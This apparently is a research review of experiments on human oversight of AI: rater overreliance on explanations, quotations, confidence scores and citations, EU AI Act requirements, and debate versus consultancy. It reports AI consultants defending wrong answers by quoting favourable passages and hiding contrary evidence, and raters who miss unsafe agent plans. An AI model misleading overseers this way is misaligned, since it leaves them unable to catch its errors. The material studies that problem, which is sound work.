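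Paying raters for accuracy didn't stop them from overrelying on the AI. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgements right. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still agreed with the AI on roughly 60% of such sentences. Larger bonuses had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. A wrong path through a maze is easy to recognise once someone looks, so extra effort may have helped more there.

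### Practised raters gained nothing from the quotations

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave with about 470 people in each group, drawn from the same pool. Many had more experience of fact-checking by then. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters were correct 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the main experiment. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the fullest display lowered it to 70.0%.

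Based on the agreement rates, accuracy with that display was about 69% in the earlier wave. Raters who saw everything were therefore about equally accurate in both waves, although unaided raters had improved by almost seven points. Many people may have adopted the AI's verdict instead of using what they had learned. However, the waves took place at different times and the researchers did not randomly assign people to have more practice, so experience may not explain the whole change.

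The study's most favourable result came when the researchers repeated the quotation display with 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone. But the repeat was open to people from all the earlier experiments, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

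An interface that passes a test with new raters may therefore need retesting after they have used it for some months, and again when the model changes. The AI checker here was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger checker would leave a different set of uncertain sentences for people to judge.

### Passages help less when the alternative is the full document

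The experiment by Irons and colleagues on threatened animals supports part of this result. Participants accepted far fewer wrong answers with retrieved passages than with an AI explanation, and no more than with the full article. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the passages than with the full article, and they rejected more right answers. Unaided raters in the DeepMind experiment had to find their own sources, so the quotations could help them more.

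The ratings suggest how an explanation can affect people who don't think they trust it more than other supporting material. Participants trusted all three kinds of material about equally, between 5.5 and 5.7 on a seven-point scale. Yet those who saw the explanation rated the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4, compared with 4.3 for the passage group and 4.1 for the full-article group. Since they also accepted more answers, they may have inferred from those decisions that the AI was accurate.

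Irons and colleagues relate the difference to older research on automation. Systems that gather information often improve people's work, but systems that also recommend a decision can make people worse at detecting mistakes.

### Candidate answers across a wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, extends beyond fact-checking. The model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public answered 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception.

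Sending uncertain questions to people raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so it doesn't establish whether the improvement was real. There was little to gain because only 8.9% of questions were ones that the AI got wrong and a majority of people got right. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

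Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. Where it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not significant.

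Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as overreliance. But people benefited mainly by taking correct suggestions, and their accuracy on the AI's errors did not fall, so the pattern doesn't show that the display made them accept more wrong answers. The researchers also noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer downside. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. One form of help offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without showing the AI's confidence. Another split the task into smaller questions and filled in editable answers where the AI was confident.

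Three raters in each condition answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. The table shows how often that answer was correct on questions the AI got wrong.

| Help given | AI used for comparison | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three candidate answers | Claude Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, many already filled in | Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

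On questions the AI had answered correctly, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with the smaller questions. Overall accuracy changed much less, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy could therefore adopt the smaller questions without noticing that its overseers now corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

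Accuracy also fell on a task that closely resembles safety oversight. When detailed plans were unsafe, raters judged them correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. With candidate answers, they therefore missed nearly one in five unsafe plans, up from about one in ten without help.

Listing alternatives did little to protect people. When the model's leading answer was wrong but another on the list was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time in one set of deception tasks and 16% in a set about values. Choosing at random from three answers would have done better. Neither the order of the answers nor a confidence score could have guided them, so the wrong answer or its explanation probably seemed more plausible.

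Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, so something other than the help may account for part of the difference. They also judged the AI right or wrong by its standalone answers, which could differ from the suggestions a rater saw. Even so, a fall of about 15 points in both comparisons is hard to dismiss.

The two 2026 studies support the warning about showing people the AI's answers, but neither tested quotations without answers. They give less support to routing. Shi and colleagues calculated that perfect routing between people and the AI would reach 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. But the routing systems they tried did 0.3 points worse on average than using whichever source was better, even when they picked the best-performing rule after seeing the results.

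### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can also withhold the AI's advice until people have reached their own conclusion, so that they have something to compare the advice with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related procedures. They call all three cognitive forcing functions because the procedures are meant to make people think before accepting advice.

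The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first and could then revise their choice, had to click to request the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

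The researchers pooled the results for the three procedures. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people followed it 48% of the time with the procedures and 64% of the time when they saw its advice immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the procedures and 8% with immediate advice. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the procedures undid only part of the harm from bad advice.

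The result was weaker for the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. Overreliance on that measure was 26% with the procedures and 30% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The three procedures did not differ significantly from each other, so the study supports making people pause or think first in some way, but doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

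People with the procedures did no better overall, because they also seem to have rejected more correct suggestions. They found the ingredient in 57% of all questions, compared with 56% for people who saw the advice immediately. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these figures imply that people rejected about 33% of correct suggestions with the procedures and 28% without them.

Participants rated the system as more complex when it used the procedures (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), although they did not find the task harder. They also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it, but neither difference was significant. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong.

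Many experiments on explanations already ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. That may be why showing a model's weights did no clear harm in the third apartment-price experiment. These studies may therefore underestimate overreliance in workplaces where people see the AI's answer immediately.

In the lease example, a rater who had to decide first would need to read thirty pages before seeing the AI's "yes", which removes much of the reason for using AI. A quicker version would ask the rater to write down what could prevent the tenant from giving notice, then show the relevant clauses, and then the answer. A rater who had written "minimum stay" would have a reason to look for clause 3. This adaptation is untested, and it would be little help to a rater who doesn't know what to write.

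### Marking what the AI is unsure about

An interface could show the overseer where an AI is likely to be wrong, if the AI can identify those places. But the evidence on confidence scores is discouraging, at least when the verdict appears beside the score. In the meal experiment, one version of the immediate advice stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw that statement did not perform significantly better than those who saw the same advice without it.

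In the DeepMind experiment, the AI's confidence on the 280 difficult sentences was never above 62%, which the display described as low. Raters who saw a verdict with this low score still agreed with wrong verdicts about 47% of the time, compared with 38.5% for unaided raters. When raters saw both the verdict and the reasoning, adding the score reduced this agreement only from about 57% to 54%.

A score of 60% may not be much of a warning, because it means the AI is more likely right than wrong. A rater should disregard the verdict only if they would do better alone. The unaided raters did do better, but a rater doing the task had no easy way of knowing that.

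Written explanations of uncertainty could be more useful because they can describe the problem. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims. One group read explanations of what made the AI more or less certain, such as a conflict between two documents. Another read ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could click to open the two source documents before choosing whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

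Participants in all three groups named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they had a written explanation. They still turned to the documents if the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. An explanation that shows where the evidence conflicts can therefore save people a search, or discourage them from looking at the evidence themselves.

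These experiments attached uncertainty to a whole answer. Marking individual passages might guide attention better in a long text, but only if the marks coincide with errors. The earlier simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that wording matched to a model's confidence can help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But Xu and colleagues' deception tasks show that confidence sometimes gives no useful signal, and on those tasks, marks based on it would send overseers to the wrong places about as often as the right ones.

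Marking also has trouble with omissions. The AI could be rightly certain that clause 9 sets a notice period of one month but mistakenly leave out clause 3, so there would be no words about clause 3 to mark. Unmarked text might also look safer because other text has a warning, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Source links raise trust even when they lead nowhere useful

Links seem to be a simpler way to let people check an answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding real, relevant sources to bare answers led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested irrelevant links in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025).

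Researchers invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any topic, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a web search based on the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

People trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. One citation, shown as a number in brackets after the answer, raised trust as much as five did.

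Participants checked the citations for just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), even though checking only required moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least once. Those who checked gave lower trust ratings, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

The experiment shows that people can respond to the presence of a source without examining it, much as they may respond to an empty reason. It doesn't show that random citations increase overreliance, because it measured trust without recording which answers were right. The researchers searched for even the relevant links after ChatGPT had answered, so the answers didn't necessarily come from those sources.

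An interface could make links harder to misuse by opening the exact passage beside the answer. In the lease example, a link to clause 9 would still confirm only the notice period. A link labelled "all clauses that limit notice" would be more useful, but the rater would have to rely on the search having found them all.

### Fewer missed errors, more rejected right answers

When overseers miss fewer errors, they often reject more right answers. The table shows both changes per 100 outputs, using the share of wrong outputs in each experiment. That share varied from one experiment to another (about 40% in the DeepMind comparison, 30% for passages, 25% for the meals and 50% for source links), so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The counts are calculated from the acceptance rates, and a dash means there is no figure to compare.

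| Change | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Time | User ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations instead of quotations with reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 8 fewer | 4 more | — | — |
| Passages instead of an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | 12 fewer | 10 more | 8 seconds longer per output | Lower trust in the AI |
| Deciding first, waiting or requesting advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 4 fewer | 4 more | 30 seconds longer in the waiting version | More complex |
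| Low confidence score added to reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 1 fewer | 1 more | Somewhat longer | — |
| Source links added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | 5 fewer | 3 fewer | — | Higher trust, in Ding and colleagues' experiment |

If missing an error is only as bad as sending a right answer for another look, the procedures in the meal experiment have almost no net benefit. If missing an error is twice as bad, the first three changes are all worthwhile, though the extra time they take could change that. Eight seconds per output adds about 13 minutes to 100 outputs, and a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes, unless the overseer can use the wait to think or do other work.

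In the DeepMind experiment, every form of help made raters slower than working unaided, and search results alone took the longest. Showing verdicts therefore did not reliably save time, and any benefit from quotations came with slower ratings. An organisation could reserve the slower displays for outputs where a missed error would do serious harm, instead of deciding only by the AI's confidence.

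### What European law asks for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's outputs), interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or override them.

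Article 13 requires the information in a system's instructions, such as its purpose and accuracy, to be concise. It does not require developers to put a one-line reason beside every output. The information must also be complete, so a firm could hardly use Article 13 to defend leaving out a known limitation. The line about clause 9 would be a poor model for such instructions because it is concise, correct and clear but incomplete.

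Knowing about automation bias may not change overseers' behaviour much. In the DeepMind experiment, a tutorial told raters with AI help to be critical of it, and the display repeated that the AI could be wrong. These warnings didn't stop them from overrelying on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. Everyone with AI help received the warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped.

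These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028.

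Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delays the Act's requirements and that its other changes are largely cosmetic. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she is unlikely to welcome stricter rules for interfaces. But the delay leaves time to settle what adequate oversight means in practice. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards that firms can follow to show compliance, and it concerned quality management. The others were in development, so the bodies could still ask firms to measure how many wrong outputs overseers accept with the interface they will actually use.

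## Does hearing the case against an answer protect a human judge?

The line about clause 9 misleads the lease rater largely because nobody mentions clause 3. One remedy is to have a second AI argue that the tenant is not yet allowed to give notice. Its task would be to persuade the rater, so it would have a strong incentive to find and quote clause 3.

### One adviser or two

Suppose a judge must choose between "yes" and "no" on the notice question without reading the lease. In consultancy, researchers pick an answer by coin toss and tell one AI, the consultant, to argue for it. If the answer is "yes", the consultant quotes clause 9. The judge can ask whether anything else in the lease limits notice, but a consultant that is trying to win will steer the conversation away from clause 3.

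In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so it defends a wrong answer only when it is mistaken. In debate, one AI argues for "yes" and another for "no", and each can reply to the other. The debater for "no" quotes clause 3 and points out that the tenant moved in five months ago, and the debater for "yes" has to rebut that.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a setup called consultancy. Most explanations in earlier experiments fit that description because they gave only one side of the case. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an alternative, reasoning that it would favour true answers as long as refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

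### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In an early study from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave human judges short opposing arguments, with quoted passages, about hard reading-comprehension questions. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), these debates did not make the judges more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their 19 participants, 12 of them student debaters at New York University, took turns arguing and judging. The questions were about science-fiction stories the judge had not read. Debaters could reveal short word-for-word quotes from the story, and the judge decided when to end the debate.

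Judges chose the right answer more often in debates between people (84%) than in consultancies, where one person argued for a single answer (74%, p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage (78% in debates, 80% in consultancies), apparently because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

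In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but only if they find it and have time to present it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgement, the debater with the right answer had not made good use of important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other. That may partly explain why the shorter debates of 2022 didn't help.

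*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI debaters did help. Twenty-one trained judges answered 47 questions of the same kind, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments. The judges were right 60% of the time with no arguments, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In each of three rounds, the two debaters had up to 150 words each and the consultant had up to 300, so the higher accuracy with debate did not come from giving judges more to read. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript.

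Consultants persuaded judges in much the same way as the lease rationale did. Khan and colleagues found that a consultant with the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would refute it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it. This accounted for 74% of mistakes in consultancies.

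The researchers also made the AI more persuasive, for example by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. When language models were the judges, more persuasive consultants lowered their accuracy, while more persuasive debaters raised it, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than its opponent. The only test of this with people compared two weaker debaters, which led to lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo did. Those two did about equally well with human judges, although the model judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other, so people and models may not find the same arguments convincing.

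One preliminary experiment compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Across all the preliminary and main experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates they read as transcripts, so argument length cannot have mattered much, at least when both sides had equal space.

Software checked every quote in these debates against the story and marked the ones that matched. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

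### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people usually already have opinions, unlike the plot of a story they haven't read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Judges gave an answer, heard from one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and answered again.

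Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The next table shows how often judges agreed with the consultant before and after hearing its case, calculated from the counts that Rahman and colleagues report.

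| Consultant argued for | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 39% | 63% |

A consultant's case moved people by 22 points when it was right and 23 when it was wrong, so the judges were evidently responding to hearing an argument, whether or not it was correct. When the consultant wrongly contradicted them, 61% of people with mainstream views gave up their correct answer, compared with 39% of sceptics. This accounts for much of the difference between the two groups, since debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both.

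Carro and colleagues used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and shorter arguments. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged one case, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference between their final scores could be chance. Pooling the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case with each other added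 nothing.

| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy without help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | — | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | — | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 49% | 58% |

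Debate was 9 or 10 points ahead in four of the five comparisons. In the fifth, the AI could hardly defend a wrong answer, so a single adviser did little harm.

### When the adviser is usually right

In all of these experiments, researchers told the consultant to defend a wrong answer about half the time. People seldom use an AI that is wrong that often, and the advantage of debate depends heavily on how often the consultant defends a wrong answer.

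The human consultancies in the experiment by Michael and colleagues show why. Judges rejected the consultant's wrong answer 60% of the time. For overall accuracy to reach 74%, they must have accepted the right answer about 88% of the time. If the adviser is right with probability p and judges go on behaving in the same way,

accuracy with one adviser = 0.88p + 0.60(1 − p)

This equals the 84% for debate when p is about 0.86. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, judges would be right more often overall by listening to it alone (about 87%) than by hearing a debate. But they would still accept 40% of its wrong answers, compared with 16% under debate. Real judges would probably also come to trust an adviser more if it was nearly always right, and so miss more of its mistakes than this calculation implies.

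*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who knew the AI was right most of the time. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. GPT-3.5, when asked directly, had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants gave a first answer and then questioned the AI for as long as they liked. Before that conversation, half of them read a short argument from the AI for each of the two answers.

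Reading both arguments made people shift less toward the AI's own answer. Their log-odds for that answer rose by an average of 1.07 if they had read both arguments and 1.60 if they hadn't. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability a person assigns to the answer. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 74% after the first shift and about 83% after the second.

People who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Across all questions, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. If the arguments made no difference on the questions the AI got right, the 4-point overall gain would mean a gain of about 16 points on the questions it got wrong.

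Participants overall scored 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the AI gave when asked directly. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, so overreliance was about 62%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't have to find the error. In most of the other cases, participants succeeded by getting the AI to contradict itself or by combining its answers to different questions. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these methods would work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

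Hearing both sides made people's probability estimates less accurate on average, because it made them less confident in an AI that was right three times out of four. According to Recchia and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found a clearer trade-off when the judges were language models. Debate helped those judges when the AI chose the wrong answer, hurt them when it chose the right one, and had no consistent advantage over open consultancy overall.

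### Looking for the other side without an opponent

A judge could also look for the case against an answer. In a further experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for around 20 minutes per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One question asked for the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 argued that one option used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming, and its list began with the exact meanings of those two words.

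The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Ten people who did their research without any AI also scored 73%. More worryingly, research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, includes participants' explanations. Many had become more confident because they found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. After accepting a wrong answer to a legal question, one wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." For each of GPT-4's wrong answers, an expert judged which of the suggested research questions would point a layperson in the right direction. On average, only 39%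 of the questions would.

A lease rater who researches notice periods would likewise find only confirmation that a one-month period is normal and that clause 9 is worded in the usual way. Finding no objection is evidence only if the search would have found one that existed, and a search that begins from the AI's argument tends to stay close to clause 9. A debater assigned to argue for "no" starts by looking for reasons the answer is wrong.

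Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential, more optimistic 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that questioning the model closely had contributed to this success. But the reanalysis found that, in the 399 conversations on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who got it wrong (5.6), and accuracy was highest among people who sent none.

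The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model is right on 70%, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the questions the person does and doesn't know. By answering what they know and copying the rest, the person scores

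0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82

People who answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers on the rest can beat both their own score and the model's without examining its reasoning. But they accept every wrong answer on the questions they don't know. The benefit also disappears as models learn more. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right, including all of those. The model is then right on half of the remaining questions, so the combined score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%, the same as the model's score alone.

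The message counts don't prove that people followed this strategy, since harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On questions about long stories, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. People had too little time to read those stories, so they would rarely have known the answers themselves.

### What it costs to doubt right answers

Fact-checking provides the clearest figures for what people lose by hearing both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims written to be hard to check. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict, which was right on 78% of the claims, with a paragraph explaining it. Others saw no verdict, only two paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

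The table shows the share of judgements that matched ChatGPT's verdict, whether or not the person had seen the verdict. Discrimination and cut-off are calculated from those shares.

| Shown with the claim | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Discrimination (d′) | Cut-off (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
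| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Replacing one explanation with two reduced people's agreement with the AI's wrong verdicts by 21 percentage points and with its right verdicts by 14. People became much less likely to agree with the AI but hardly better at telling when it was right. The AI was right 78% of the time, so for every 100 claims, people accepted about 5 fewer wrong verdicts and rejected about 11 more right ones. Showing two explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. At 78%, it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

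Each condition had only 16 people, so these figures are rough. People who saw both explanations also didn't see a verdict, which may account for some of the drop in overreliance, as it seems to have done when Google DeepMind's raters saw quotations alone. Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations with the AI's answer visible, and people still accepted fewer answers of both kinds than they did with one-sided explanations.

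Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided. When people saw both explanations, 42% of the reasons they gave were about which side was more convincing. Another 27% were that both explanations supported the same verdict, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. Judges can't count on that clue with a model that argues competently for either side.

Sometimes the two explanations contradicted each other on a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. He was third in the explanation supporting the claim and fifth in the one opposing it. Both cited Wikipedia, and a reader without access to the article could only guess which figure was invented. Khan and colleagues gave their judges verified quotes to use in such cases, which may be one reason debate did so well in their experiment. In the Wikipedia study, people who saw both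 explanations were no more accurate than people who saw the Wikipedia passages, though reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation.

An opponent also argues against the AI's favourite answer, whereas the lists of candidate answers in Shi and colleagues' study included no argument against it.

In the lease case, an opponent helps because clause 3 is decisive and the rater can read it in a few seconds. Now suppose the tenant moved in two years ago, so "yes" is right. A debater assigned to argue "no" can still quote clause 3 accurately and leave out the move-in date. The debater for "yes" then has to point out that the first year is over, and a rater who stops reading before that reply will reject the right answer for a reason that is true but incomplete.

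## How should an oversight method be tested with human judges?

No experiment has yet separated the effect of an explanation's brevity from the effects of properties that usually come with it, such as fewer factors and fewer hedges. To do that, researchers would give several groups of people the same wrong outputs, change one property of the explanation at a time, and count how many outputs each group accepts. They would also need to compare the results with several baselines, because the same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline.

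### What to compare the explanation with

Suppose researchers test one-line reasons like the one about clause 9, using an AI that is right on 80% of leases. Some judges see the AI's answer and its reason. Others see the same answer with no explanation, or with an empty one such as "The AI answered after reading the lease." Another group works from the lease alone, without any AI.

Researchers can add two more comparisons without recruiting extra judges. The first, "AI alone", is the score from accepting every AI answer unread. The second, "plain deference", is the score judges would get if they kept their own answer when they felt sure and copied the AI's otherwise. Many people may have done this in the conversations that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed. Researchers can calculate the plain deference score from the unaided judges' answers and confidence ratings. The figures below are invented.

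| Condition | Correct decisions | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 63% | 45% (same mistake made unaided) |
| AI alone | 80% | 100% |
| Plain deference | 82% | 80% |
| AI answer, no explanation | 78% | 50% |
| AI answer, empty explanation | 80% | 60% |
| AI answer, one-line reason | 82% | 60% |

Judges who see the one-line reason are 19 points more accurate than unaided judges, but accepting every output unread does almost as well, and plain deference does equally well. Researchers who compared them only with unaided judges would miss this. Judges who see the reason also accept wrong outputs 10 points more often than judges who see unexplained answers. An empty explanation has the same effect, so any text beside the answer would apparently cause the increase. Without that comparison, researchers might blame the reason's brevity or content. Accuracy alone also doesn't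 show the reason's real advantage over deference, which is that judges who see it catch 40% of the errors, while deferring judges catch only 20%.

Comparisons matter just as much in real studies. Jacobs and colleagues included a group that saw advice without explanations. Without that group, they might have blamed their lists of four factors for harm that came mostly from the wrong advice itself. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study that used language models as judges, found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of its tasks. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

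The AI-alone score matters more as AI improves. Fok and Weld ask whether people should let an AI act alone once its performance is superhuman. If accepting every AI output gives the highest accuracy, the case for human judges has to depend on which errors they catch and how much harm those errors would have done.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Once researchers know how the judge and the AI each perform alone, they can also work out why the two together fall short. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* does this by comparing real judges with an ideal one. Suppose the AI and an unaided judge each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about leases. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 30 and the judge on 10.

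Always following the AI gives 80 right answers, which is the baseline. An ideal judge who always knew whom to follow would get 90. Suppose a real judge follows the AI in 34 of the 40 disagreements, 27 times when it is right and 7 times when it is wrong. This judge also gets 80 right (50 + 27 + 3). An ideal judge who also had to follow the AI 34 times would follow it in all 30 cases where it is right and only 4 where it is wrong, and would get 86.

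The real judge is therefore 10 answers short of the ideal. The judge loses 4 of them by following the AI too often (90 − 86) and 6 by following it in the wrong cases (86 − 80). These are the framework's reliance loss and discrimination loss, each expressed as a share of the gap between the baseline and the ideal, here 40% and 60%. Payoffs can also replace counts, so that accepting a wrong answer is penalized more than rejecting a right one.

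The framework changes the usual interpretation of Bansal and colleagues' results on logic questions. People followed the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so making people more sceptical in general would hardly have helped. The main calculation assumes an ideal judge with knowledge that no person could have, but a more conservative version supported the same conclusions.

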